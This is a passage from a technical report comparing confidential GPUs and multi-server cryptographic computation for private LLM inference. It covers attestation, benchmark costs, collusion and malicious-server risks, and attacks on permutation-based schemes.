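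NVIDIA's white paper may have added to the confusion. In it, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories" but don't explain what this means for the GPU. Their stated goals are narrower. They promise to protect against devices that tap the PCIe bus or the server's ordinary memory modules, but treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

NVIDIA reasons that common tapping tools cannot reach the wires between the H100's processor and its memory chips, because both sit inside the same sealed package. Gu and colleagues think that opening the package to probe it would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. The RTX PRO 6000, a newer and smaller server GPU, has its memory chips outside the package and encrypts its traffic with them, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The notes mention no such encryption for the H100 or its successor,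 the B200.

A firewall and a sealed package protect an H100's memory from the operator, but the data in that memory is not encrypted. The virtual machine's data is encrypted in its memory modules, so someone who taps them finds only ciphertext.

### Attestation, step by step

These barriers help only if they are turned on, and the operator controls whether they are, so the user needs evidence from the chip itself that they are on. Gu and colleagues traced this evidence for the H100 from the factory to the final check.

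During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret device key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. Software cannot read or change the key.

As the GPU starts, each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. The GPU also records measurements, which are hashes of firmware and settings. It mixes its secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. Altered firmware would produce a different attestation key, so it cannot sign with the original one. The GPU uses its device key to sign the attestation key's certificate.

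**The certificate chain.** The verifier, the program that checks the evidence, receives five certificates. The chain starts with NVIDIA's root certificate, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the unit that registers new devices, the device key, and the attestation key. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root and build a false chain on it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

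If the certificate chain is valid, the verifier requests a report signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and the card's firmware.

The verifier needs reference values to compare the hashes with. NVIDIA publishes these in a signed file of acceptable measurements for each version of the driver and the firmware. The verifier fetches the two files that match the report, checks their signatures and compares every record. Verification fails if any record doesn't match; otherwise, the user can set the GPU's ready flag and start work.

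The verifier can run inside the virtual machine or as an outside service. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's outside service checks the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements, and attestation typically happens once, at startup. The virtual machine can then receive secrets such as the key to a model's weights. *OpenPcc* repeats attestation more often because its tokens expire after five minutes.

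The processor produces its evidence in a similar way, with a key certified by Intel or AMD, but it measures the virtual machine. Neither company can say what a particular service's virtual machine should contain, so the service has to publish the expected measurements itself. Cohere's measurements cover the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the program that runs the model. The virtual machine starts from a read-only file system, and a policy restricts which other programs may run.

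### How the two reports fit together

Valid signatures on both reports show that a genuine processor and a genuine GPU exist, but not that the two are connected. An operator could run the virtual machine on a server with an unprotected GPU and forward a report from a confidential GPU elsewhere.

The software in the virtual machine closes this gap. Its NVIDIA driver opens an encrypted session with one GPU, collects that GPU's report, and sends the prompt to the same GPU. The processor's report shows which software the virtual machine started with. If that software includes a trustworthy driver and serving program, the client can rely on the GPU report to come from the GPU that receives the prompt. An operator who substituted a driver that misreported the GPU would change the measurement in the processor's report, provided that the measurement covers the driver.

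The GPU's protection therefore depends on the virtual machine's. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive data before the GPU does and has full authority to configure the card, so anyone who takes over the virtual machine in effect defeats the GPU's protection too.

### What a valid attestation proves

Suppose that every check passes. The client then knows that, when the hardware produced the reports,

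- a processor and a GPU with keys certified by their makers were running in confidential mode, with debugging off;
- their firmware matched versions that the makers had approved;
- the virtual machine had started from software with a particular hash;
- that virtual machine had supplied the public key that the client is about to use.

All of this assumes that the makers' keys are safe and that the hardware measures correctly. Even then, a matching hash does not show that the software is secure. An attacker who exploited a bug in the code that reads prompts could run commands inside the virtual machine, usually without changing the hash, because the hardware measures programs only when they load.

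Users also can't learn what a program does from its hash. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that the program with that hash was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party controls the build, the others cannot be sure that party added nothing. They prefer a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published source and get an identical file. Without one, a service could pass attestation while running a program that records every prompt. *OpenPcc* finds that Apple publishes the software images its servers run but not enough of the source and build process for outsiders to rebuild them.

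The result also depends on what the client checks. The *OpenPcc* client accepts a processor whose status is "out of date", meaning it lacks current security updates. This keeps the service available when a patch is late, but it also means accepting machines with known weaknesses. The paper's design calls for comparing all the published measurements, but its description of the client mentions only one for the virtual machine, the hash of its virtual firmware. TDX records the operating system and later software separately, so a client that checked only the firmware hash would not notice a modified serving program.

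Sometimes the user cannot judge part of what was measured. Biderman and colleagues ran their prototype on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which supplied closed-source code for the virtual machine. They acknowledge that their demonstration therefore still required trust in Azure, the party the design was supposed to exclude. A provider can avoid this by publishing that code or letting customers supply their own.

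Attestation may not identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that fetches encrypted weights after it starts, so that one approved program can serve many models. The loader's hash is the same whichever model it loads. To prove to users that they are talking to the advertised model, the loader must also check and report a hash of the weights. The three-server method has the same limitation.

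A valid attestation report does not guarantee that the machine will keep running. Whoever owns the server can always unplug it, so NVIDIA and *OpenPcc* both exclude denial of service from their guarantees.

### Native and bridged accelerators

Accelerators are GPUs and other chips that do the heavy arithmetic for AI. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish accelerators with native TEE support from those that a designer bridges to a processor's TEE.

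A native accelerator, such as the H100, isolates its own memory, decrypts incoming data, encrypts its results and signs its own attestation reports. A bridged accelerator lacks these features or does not use them. The designer attaches it to a TEE on the processor and blocks everything else on the machine from accessing it. The designer can do this by restricting which processor cores may communicate with the accelerator, or by treating the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected area.

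Bridging works with chips that were not designed for confidential computing. Its main weakness is that data crosses the connection to the accelerator unencrypted, so an operator with a PCIe analyser could read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the approach "is not airtight" and may be open to some side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect signs such as timing. The designer also has to isolate the accelerator's memory and turn off its debugging features. Because the accelerator does not sign a report of its own, the user has to infer its condition from the processor's report.

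| | Native, as on the H100 | Bridged |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the link to the processor | Encrypted | Plain |
| What keeps the host out of the accelerator | The accelerator's own firewall | Access rules set by the processor or hypervisor |
| Evidence about the accelerator | A report signed by the accelerator | None of its own |
| Choice of hardware | Only models with the feature | Potentially any accelerator |

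Native support can take two forms. The H100 uses two TEEs, one on the processor and one on the GPU, and the virtual machine decrypts the prompt and encrypts it again for the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a version with a single TEE, in which only the accelerator has the key and the processor passes along ciphertext that it cannot read. Users would then no longer have to trust the virtual machine, with its operating system and libraries. The drawback for language models is that the serving program on the processor handles the plain text, the conversion into tokens and the weights, as Biderman and colleagues note. A single-TEE design would have to move that work onto the accelerator.

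### Large models and the links between GPUs

Llama 3 8B takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits easily in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. But a model with 400 billion weights takes 400 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, which would fill five H100s and leave no room for conversations.

Operators spread such models across several GPUs. One common method gives each GPU a slice of every weight matrix, so the GPUs must combine their partial results at least once in every layer. These results are computed from the user's text, and they travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, often through separate switch chips. A system that encrypts only the link to the CPU leaves the partial results exposed.

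The first confidential software for the H100 avoided the problem by allowing only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to a single virtual machine. No other customer shares the links, and attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. But the mode encrypts only the traffic between the GPUs and the processor. Data on NVLink is unencrypted because the Hopper generation has no hardware that can encrypt it quickly enough. When a service runs a large model across several H100 or H200 GPUs, an operator with physical access who managed to tap the links or switches could read that data.

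Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has encryption circuits for NVLink. A respondent in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, says these run at close to the link's full speed. Software support came later. According to NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025, a confidential virtual machine could still use only one B200, a Blackwell GPU. A user in the forum thread later reported eight B200s working together with NVLink encryption under version 590 of the driver. By 2026, NVIDIA listed NVLink encryption for servers with up to eight B200s or B300s and had tested a model with 397 billion weights on B300s in confidential mode.

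Blackwell was also meant to eliminate staging buffers. Under two standards, TDISP and IDE, the processor checks the GPU's identity before letting it access the virtual machine's private memory, and circuits at each end of the PCIe link encrypt everything that crosses it. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster because the software no longer has to copy and encrypt each piece of data. It should also be safer, because staging buffers require programmers to decide which data to encrypt. The unencrypted headers that Gu and colleagues found show how easily programmers can leave something out.

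This change requires not just the GPU but also the processor, any switch on the PCIe link, the firmware and the operating system to support the standards. According to Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers with version 590 of the driver, and Linux received its first support for PCIe link encryption only in February 2026.

Some models are too large for an eight-GPU server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest at up to a few trillion weights. At one byte each, even one trillion weights would need more than the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in an eight-GPU H100 server. Using several servers brings back the problem of protecting the links between them. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA listed GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential mode, so data for another server has to pass through the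 virtual machine first.

NVIDIA's answer is to make the protected unit larger. Its next generation, Rubin, comes in a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs over NVLink. NVIDIA lists the rack as in full production. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, confidential computing extends across the whole rack at close to unencrypted speed.

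## What does each approach cost in time, traffic and money?

With three servers, a model with seven billion weights takes minutes and gigabytes of traffic to produce one token. A confidential GPU generates tokens with a model of similar size at more than 90% of its normal speed. The gap is enormous, but its exact size is uncertain because these figures come from different machines and networks.

### LLaMA-7B on three servers

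Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B under PUMA on three rented cloud servers, each with 128 virtual processor cores and a terabyte of memory. They used no GPUs. The network carried 20 gigabits per second, and a message and its reply took about 0.15 milliseconds, as they might within one data centre. The headline figure of just under five minutes per token was for an eight-token prompt, and the detailed measurements are somewhat better:

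| Prompt | Tokens generated | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 1 | 122 s | 0.91 GB |
| 8 tokens | 1 | 200 s | 1.79 GB |
| 8 tokens | 2 | 365 s | 3.86 GB |

The network accounts for little of this time. A 20-gigabit link can carry 1.79 gigabytes in 0.7 seconds, and even ten thousand rounds would add only 1.5 seconds. The processors must have spent most of the 200 seconds on arithmetic, so GPUs could probably make the system much faster. Dong and colleagues suggest that GPUs and lower-precision numbers could eventually bring the time down to seconds.

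Traffic grows in proportion to prompt length, at about 0.22 gigabytes per token. Matrix products account for at most 15% of it. For each token, they produce about 42,500 numbers in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers, which comes to 33 megabytes if all three servers send each number as eight bytes. The rest of the traffic comes from truncation, comparisons, curves and the table lookup at the start.

The second token required another 2.06 gigabytes, more than the first. If the servers had reused the stored K and V values, only one new token would have passed through the layers, requiring about 0.22 gigabytes. The measured figure is close to what nine tokens would need, which suggests that the servers processed the whole text again.

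At five minutes per token, a 200-token reply takes about 17 hours. At 164 seconds per token, the time the second token took, it takes about nine hours. Both estimates assume every token takes equally long. If the servers reprocess the growing text for each token, the reply would take considerably longer.

Newer work has improved on PUMA, at least for smaller models. *CipherPrune* (2025) describes a method that discards unimportant tokens as text moves through the model, so later layers have less to compute. The method was designed for two parties, but the paper's three-server version ran 2.8 to 4.6 times faster than PUMA on BERT-Large and GPT2-Large, which both have fewer than a billion weights. The same speedup would cut PUMA's 200 seconds to between 43 and 71, but the gain may be smaller for an eight-token prompt, which has few tokens to discard.

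Larger models would take much longer. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) projects from PUMA's second-token time that a model with 70 billion weights would take about 27 minutes per token and one with 405 billion would take 2.6 hours. An unprotected 70-billion-weight model takes tens of milliseconds per token on a GPU server.

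The traffic projections of 21 and 119 gigabytes per token are probably too high. They are proportional to the number of weights, but three-server traffic depends mainly on the size of each layer's output. Llama 2 70B has ten times as many weights as the 7B model, but its matrix products produce only about five times as many numbers per token.

### Faster inference with one-time keys

SIGMA, a system published in 2024, runs function secret sharing on GPUs, using large keys prepared in advance. In its successor, FuseFSS, the servers handle every curve the same way, by making a batch of comparisons and then looking up the coefficients of the polynomial that applies. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran LLaMA-7B under both systems on two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, one for each server.

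| Input | SIGMA, time | FuseFSS, time | SIGMA, keys | FuseFSS, keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 6.1 s | 5.6 s | 72 GB | 69 GB |
| 32 tokens | 7.7 s | 6.5 s | 96 GB | 90 GB |
| 64 tokens | 10.9 s | 8.9 s | 146 GB | 134 GB |

Both systems are far faster than PUMA, partly because they use GPUs, but they offer different protection. In each system, two servers do the computing and one may be corrupted, so there is no honest majority. Both systems also depend on a dealer, a separate party that makes the keys and could break privacy by colluding with either server. Ma and colleagues also treat the model's weights as public unless they state otherwise, so their method mainly protects prompts.

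The times in the table exclude generating and sending the keys. FuseFSS needs 3.9 seconds to generate 69 gigabytes of keys for a 16-token input, and sending them over a network like PUMA's would take another 28 seconds. Adding these to the time in the table gives a total of about 37 seconds, still well below PUMA's 200 seconds. But each key works only once, so 200 such passes would use about 14 terabytes of keys.

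The advantage disappears in some tests that count the keys. Dong and colleagues calculated that distributing SIGMA's keys for one 128-token input to BERT-Base, a small language model, would take 53 seconds on a five-gigabit network. That is almost twice as long as PUMA took for the entire computation. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project 1.4 terabytes of keys per pass, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a 9.4-gigabit network, compared with about 115 seconds for the computation itself.

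A service could prepare keys overnight and use them during the day, as long as it prepared enough. Huang and colleagues simulated this with ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network. Over a slow network, the service handled about six queries per second while it had keys and 0.4 after they ran out. In one simulation with too few keys, jobs waited more than 300 seconds.

### What distance adds

PUMA's designers tested it on a very fast network, but links between independent operators would usually be slower. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of slower links using BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights, and a 128-token input.

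They emulated two parties on a single machine, counted the rounds and measured the messages, then calculated how long these would take on different networks. Their main protocol splits numbers into bits for comparisons, as PUMA does, but uses two-party sharing, which needs random numbers prepared in advance for multiplication. The results are better evidence of how delays affect such protocols than of how fast a three-server system would run.

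| Network | Round trip | Bandwidth | Splitting into bits | Function secret sharing | Function secret sharing, with keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.02 ms | 1 GB/s | 8.2 s | 2.3 s | 24 s |
| Slow wide-area | 70 ms | 70 MB/s | 232 s | 47 s | 301 s |
| Fast wide-area | 70 ms | 50 GB/s | 182 s | 33 s | 38 s |

The computation took 8.2 seconds on a local network and 232 on a slow wide-area one, mostly because the servers waited longer for replies. At 50 gigabytes per second, it took 5.2 seconds on a local network and 182 on a wide-area one. The longer round trip therefore added about 177 seconds, which implies roughly 2,500 rounds of communication. Lower bandwidth added the other 50 seconds on the slow wide-area network, enough time to send about 3.5 gigabytes. Buying 700 times the bandwidth would thus save less than a quarter of the total time.

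BERT-Base has 12 layers and LLaMA-7B has 32. If a system needed the same number of rounds per layer for both, LLaMA-7B would need about 6,700 rounds per token. If each round took 70 milliseconds, waiting alone would take almost eight minutes per token, and faster GPUs would not shorten it. If the servers were in neighbouring data centres with a two-millisecond round trip, the same rounds would take about 13 seconds.

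Batching helps a service that has many requests at once, because the servers can send the messages for all of them together. On the fast wide-area network, processing 128 inputs at a time increased throughput 51-fold. The average was 3.4 seconds per input, but all 128 users would have waited more than seven minutes for the batch to finish. Batching would therefore suit overnight document classification better than a chatbot.

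### Why traffic dominates the bill

Huang and colleagues also estimated costs from Amazon's cloud prices. A machine with one GPU cost about $0.001 per second. The fast connection cost $0.02 per gigabyte, plus $0.0236 per second for the port, which was more than twenty times the machine's price per second. They found that the cost of secure multi-party computation depends mainly on how much data the parties send.

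For BERT-Base, sending 3.5 gigabytes costs about seven cents. With large batches, each machine spends less than four seconds per input, which costs under half a cent. Function secret sharing sends less data during the computation, but distributing about 18 gigabytes of keys would cost another 36 cents. Preparing the keys in advance hides the delay from the user but does not reduce the cost.

At $0.02 per gigabyte, PUMA's traffic costs about four cents for each token after the first, or about $8 for a 200-token reply if traffic per token stays constant. This excludes the rent for three large servers, which would take nine hours or more to generate that reply.

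The machines also use electricity while they wait. For the smaller models Huang and colleagues tested, idle processors and GPUs used up to nearly half of the energy. Large batches reduce this waste for the same reason they improve throughput.

### How much memory the shares need

An unprotected server usually stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with seven billion weights takes 14 gigabytes. Under replicated secret sharing with 64-bit numbers, each server holds two eight-byte summands for every weight, so the same model takes 112 gigabytes per server and 336 gigabytes across all three.

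| Model | Unprotected, 16-bit | Each of three servers | All three servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 14 GB | 112 GB | 336 GB |
| 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 1.12 TB | 3.36 TB |
| 405 billion weights | 810 GB | 6.48 TB | 19.4 TB |

PUMA's servers had a terabyte of memory each, enough for the 7B model but not for one ten times larger. Moving the work to GPUs, as Dong and colleagues suggest, would make memory scarcer. An 80-gigabyte H100 can hold five copies of the ordinary 7B model, but one server's shares of the model would need two H100s. The stored K and V values would also take eight times as much space as they do at 16 bits.

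Ordinary services can shrink a model by rounding its weights to eight or four bits. Rounding helps three-server computation much less, because the shared numbers must be large enough to hold the results of multiplications as well as the weights. A confidential GPU stores weights in the same format as an ordinary GPU, so the service can still use rounded weights.

### What confidential mode costs on a GPU

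Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed measurements of confidential GPUs in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. Several of them work for Phala, which sells confidential computing services. The GPU cloud company io.net helped fund the study. The researchers ran three models on single H100 and H200 GPUs with confidential mode off and on, using vLLM, a common program for serving language models. The table shows the results for one request at a time.

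| GPU and model | Tokens per second, off | Tokens per second, on | Loss | Wait for first token, off | Wait for first token, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama 3.1 8B | 132.4 | 123.3 | 6.9% | 24 ms | 29 ms |
| H100, Phi-3 14B | 69.8 | 66.6 | 4.6% | 46 ms | 55 ms |
| H100, Llama 3.1 70B | 2.5 | 2.5 | about 0 | 513 ms | 511 ms |
| H200, Llama 3.1 8B | 132.8 | 121.0 | 8.8% | 30 ms | 36 ms |
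| H200, Phi-3 14B | 73.0 | 68.4 | 6.2% | 42 ms | 52 ms |
| H200, Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.3% | 420 ms | 436 ms |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the loss stays below 7% for most typical queries. They attribute it mainly to encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU, since the GPU's own calculations run at normal speed. This also explains why the first token is slowed more. For the two smaller models, the wait for the first token increased by 18% to 26%, but this added only 5 to 11 milliseconds, which a user would not notice.

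A ten-second reply that takes 7% longer takes 10.7 seconds. On the H100, a 200-token reply from Llama 3.1 8B would take about 1.65 seconds with confidential mode on and 1.54 seconds with it off.

The near-zero loss for the 70B model may understate the loss in a well-tuned service. To fit the model on one GPU, Zhu and colleagues rounded its weights to four bits, which reduced them to about 35 gigabytes. The H100 they used can read that much memory in nine milliseconds, yet each token took about 400. Something in the software was making the model very slow, so the delay from encryption was a small share of the total time. A well-tuned service would generate tokens faster, and the same delay would be a larger share.

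Serving many requests together reduced the loss on the H100, from 6.9% to 3.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. It helped less on the H200, and for Phi-3 the loss rose from 6.2% to 7.4%.

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich measured similar throughput losses of 4% to 8% on H100s, which also shrank as batches and inputs grew. Because these researchers work at a university, the match between their figures and Phala's makes it less likely that commercial interest shaped the results.

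These losses raise the cost of each token. A GPU that loses 7% of its throughput needs 7.5% more time for the same number of tokens, so each token costs 7.5% more if the rent is the same. A provider may also charge extra for confidential machines.

Some services could do without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on one Intel processor with a list price of $2,130. Running it in a confidential virtual machine reduced throughput by 5.5% to 10.7% compared with the bare machine, while an ordinary virtual machine reduced it by 1.8% to 5.4%. In the confidential virtual machine, the model still produced tokens faster than people typically read. The researchers found that confidential processors using Intel's built-in circuits for matrix multiplication could be more cost-efficient than confidential H100s.

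Both GPU studies used the Hopper generation. NVIDIA's own tests are the main evidence for Blackwell Ultra, the newer generation that includes the B300. The Hopper percentages may not carry over, because a faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner, so a fixed delay on the link becomes a larger share of the total time unless the link also improves.

### When confidential computing costs more

The low figures apply to a model that stays on one GPU. A 1,000-token prompt sent to the GPU as token numbers is only a few kilobytes, whereas Llama 3.1 8B is about 16 gigabytes. Encrypting the model adds little delay if a service loads it once a day. If a service keeps swapping dozens of models in and out of the same GPU, encryption delays every swap, often while a user is waiting. Moving the K and V values of idle conversations to the processor's memory and back adds the same kind of repeated delay.

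Training a model across several servers is harder still. After each step, the GPUs usually have to combine their changes to the weights, which can take up as much space as the model. On Hopper GPUs in confidential mode, this data has to pass through the virtual machine and be encrypted on the way. The benchmarks above measured only inference, so a 7% loss there is not an estimate of the loss in distributed training.

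Even inference can become much slower when it uses more than one chip. When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model over two Intel processors, the performance loss grew to between 12% and 24%. The connection between the processors encrypts all traffic, and the software for confidential virtual machines could not reliably keep data in the memory nearest the processor that needed it. Llama 2 70B did not fit in one processor's memory, and on two processors it took longer than the 200 milliseconds per token that the researchers considered acceptable.

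### How far the figures can be compared

Even cryptographic systems are difficult to compare with one another. Das and colleagues examined 62 of them and checked every pair for differences in factors such as the model, security assumptions, network and costs counted. Of the 1,891 pairs, only one was directly comparable, because one team had deliberately reimplemented the other's system. In 1,422 pairs, the systems made different assumptions about the parties or their behaviour. They also found that every reported speedup coincided with some change besides the cryptography, such as a simpler model or different hardware.

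None of the benchmark studies above runs the same workload under both approaches. Das and colleagues exclude systems that rely only on trusted hardware. Huang and colleagues compare secure multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption but not with confidential GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues dismiss secure multi-party computation as impractical based on earlier literature, without measuring it.

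PUMA took 164 seconds for its second token, while Llama 3.1 8B took about eight milliseconds per token on a confidential H100, which is roughly 20,000 times faster. Much of that difference arises because PUMA ran 2023 software on ordinary processors instead of a GPU. But even if better hardware and software made PUMA 100 times faster with all three servers on a local network, the confidential GPU would still be about 200 times faster. FuseFSS already uses recent GPUs, and it took 5.6 seconds for a 16-token input, not counting the keys. That is about 700 times as long as the H100 took per token.

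There is a similar gap in model size. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model anyone has run under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, and SIGMA ran it in 2024. One later system handled 16.4 billion weights but used only about 2.8 billion for each token. Another reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation. NVIDIA has tested a model with 397 billion weights in confidential mode.

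## What if the three servers collude or depart from the protocol?

Three-server computation takes thousands of times longer than a confidential GPU, but its users don't have to trust a chip maker. They have to trust instead that no two of the servers' operators will combine their shares and, in PUMA, that every server will follow the protocol.

### What two servers can do together

A server can recover a secret if another server sends it the one summand it lacks. Recovering LLaMA-7B's weights this way takes one eight-byte number per weight, or 56 gigabytes, which the network in PUMA's tests could carry in about 22 seconds. Recovering a 1,000-token prompt takes eight kilobytes.

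Nobody else would notice the collusion, because the third server receives the same messages as before, the answers stay correct, and the user has no attestation report to check. The 56-gigabyte transfer might not stand out either, since PUMA's servers exchange that much while generating about 27 tokens. Two operators can also collude long afterwards if both kept their shares of old prompts.

The weights are especially exposed because the servers reuse the same shares for every request. A thief who copies server 0's shares in January and server 1's in June has the whole model. The servers can guard against this by regularly adding fresh random numbers that sum to zero to the shares, which changes the shares but not the weights. Shares stolen before a change then cannot be combined with shares stolen after it to recover the model. This works only if the operators delete the old shares, and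 outsiders cannot confirm that they have.

### Three rival cloud companies

PUMA suggests Amazon, Google and Microsoft as hosts and considers it reasonable to assume that they would not collude. This is commercially plausible, because each company would risk its cloud business for data that it could not openly use, and would have to trust a competitor to keep the secret. But two servers could also fall under the same control without the companies colluding.

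Suppose a start-up rents one server from each company and runs the service itself. Its engineers can log in to all three machines, so they, or an intruder who steals one engineer's credentials, can read every prompt and weight without help from the cloud companies. To avoid this, three separate organisations would each have to run a server. The organisation that administers a server and the cloud company that hosts it could then both read that server's shares. If two of the organisations rented from Amazon, Amazon could read two sets of shares.

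Shared software causes a similar problem, because all three servers would normally run the same release of PUMA on similar operating systems. An attacker who found a flaw in the code that reads incoming messages could use it against each server in turn, and a malicious update could reach all three at once. Three independently written versions would reduce this risk, but someone would have to build and maintain them.

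A flaw shared by all three servers can be a greater risk than separate break-ins, and adding a third company does not reduce it. For illustration, if each server independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.03%. If there is also a 0.1% chance of a flaw that opens all three, that flaw is more than three times as likely to expose the data as separate break-ins.

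Rivalry also offers little protection against a court. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American companies, so a US court could order two of them to hand over any shares they had kept. Together, those shares would reveal the underlying data, though one company's shares alone would not. Putting the servers in different countries would make such an order harder to enforce, but the greater distance would add network delay.

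### Independence costs speed

Huang and colleagues treat their local-network results only as an optimistic reference point because servers in one place are less likely to be independent. PUMA's published speeds come from a network with a round-trip time of 0.15 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so those servers could have been at most 15 kilometres apart.

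Every additional 100 kilometres between servers adds at least a millisecond to the round trip. LLaMA-7B needs about 6,700 rounds per token, as estimated earlier, so each token would take almost seven seconds longer.

Neighbouring data centres are a possible compromise. All three cloud companies have data centres in northern Virginia, for example, so separate organisations could run servers there with short round trips. This would protect against a dishonest administrator at one company about as well as greater distance would, but it would not protect against a court with authority over all three sites.

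### What a malicious server can do

PUMA's security proof assumes that every server sends the correct numbers. In the earlier multiplication example, server 0 should send 14 to server 2. If it sends 15 instead and changes its own copy to match, the three summands become 15, 10 and 7. They total 32, which is 0 modulo 16, so the servers continue as if 5 times 3 were 0. Server 2 cannot detect the change because the mask makes every value equally likely.

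A malicious server cannot see the secret, but it can add a known amount to it. At the last layer, where the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, the server could add a large number to one token's score to make the user's device choose that token. By repeating this for each token of the answer, the server could write the whole answer without being able to read the prompt.

Errors can also leak secrets. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called selective failure, in which a server adds an error just before a comparison. Suppose the servers are testing whether a secret is negative, and one of them adds 100. The result changes only if the secret was between −100 and −1. If the attacker can tell whether the answer changed, perhaps because the user complains or tries again, it learns something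 about the secret. The paper covers a two-server system, but the attack works wherever a server can add an error undetected.

### How the other servers can catch it

Replicated sharing already lets the recipient of a revealed result check for some tampering, because two servers hold each summand. If one server changes only its own copy, the recipient will see that the two copies differ. This check does not catch the false multiplication above, because both copies of the changed summand are 15.

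A malicious-secure protocol therefore also has to check the calculations. In Boyle and colleagues' protocol, each server proves to the other two that it computed its messages correctly. The proof reveals no shares and is much shorter than the messages. Other protocols attach a tag to every number, equal to the number multiplied by a secret key that no single server knows.

Suppose the servers work modulo 17 and the key is 7. The number 5 then has the tag 7 × 5 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17. A server that changes 5 to 6 must also add 7 to the tag, and without the key it has a one in 17 chance of guessing that amount. The design by Xue and colleagues uses a modulus of 2⁶¹ − 1 and three separate tags, which reduces the chance of accepting a false value to about 2⁻¹⁸⁰ for each batch of checks.

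The modulus has to be prime for this to work so well. Modulo 16, a server could add 8 to a number, and the tag would then have to change by 8 times the key. That product is always 0 or 8, so the server would guess the right change half the time. PUMA works modulo 2⁶⁴ and has the same problem, so adding such tags to it would also require larger numbers.

Most of these protocols stop if a check fails, so a malicious server can still prevent users from getting answers. It can no longer pass off a false answer as correct.

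### The price of malicious security

Privformer was an early three-server system for transformers with malicious security. *Mosformer* reports that Privformer runs about five times slower than Ditto, a semi-honest system, on the original transformer design. Comparisons account for about half of Privformer's running time on a local network and more than 80% on a wide-area one. Privformer also replaces softmax with a simpler function, which requires retraining the model, and it does not support BERT or GPT models.

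Mosformer reduces the overhead by using function secret sharing for comparisons. The servers make the one-time keys without an outside dealer and check that the keys are well formed. During inference, they repeat parts of the computation so that the honest servers can detect a false result. Cheng and colleagues found it to be 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than Privformer and Falcon, an earlier malicious-secure system.

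They also report that Mosformer is faster than several semi-honest systems, including PUMA and Ditto, but the comparison doesn't show how much malicious security slows a system down. It covers only the time after the keys are ready, and Mosformer also saves time by using smaller numbers for some steps, which a semi-honest system could do too. The tests used BERT and GPT-2, which are much smaller than LLaMA-7B. Xue and colleagues compare two versions of the same design and estimate that malicious security makes it 2.5 to 3.5 times slower, which is probably a better guide.

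None of these three-server checks helps if two servers collude, and none shows that the model owner supplied the right weights.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) solves the second problem for models whose weights are public. Its protocol uses two servers, both of which may be malicious as long as they do not collude. The user checks the answer against information that the model owner publishes with the weights. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and adds no work for the servers beyond ordinary inference. A user can run Llama 2 70B with 179 megabytes of local storage, instead of the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model at home. The protocol is a much more practical way to hide prompts than PUMA, but a company that wants to keep its weights secret cannot use it.

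### Shortcuts that reveal shuffled values

To avoid much of the traffic that the nonlinear steps cause, several systems shuffle the numbers and reveal them to one party. A function such as GELU acts on each number separately, so that party can apply it to the shuffled list and return the results for the others to put back in order.

- *PermLLM* (2024) describes a system in which the model provider and the user compute on shares, with a third party that helps only during preparation. It reveals shuffled values at the nonlinear steps, and ran a model with more than six billion weights.
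- STIP shuffles the columns of the weight matrices and gives the user a matching shuffle for the prompt. A cloud server then runs the whole model on shuffled data at nearly normal speed.
- Centaur works much like STIP but uses secret sharing for most of the attention calculation, because some of the shuffles in STIP cancel out there.

An attacker can recover the prompt without finding the right order. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, guess the prompt one token at a time and check each guess. This avoids trying all the possible orders, which the designers argued nobody could do. A list of 1,000 numbers has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ of them, as Pal, Choi and colleagues point out in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*.

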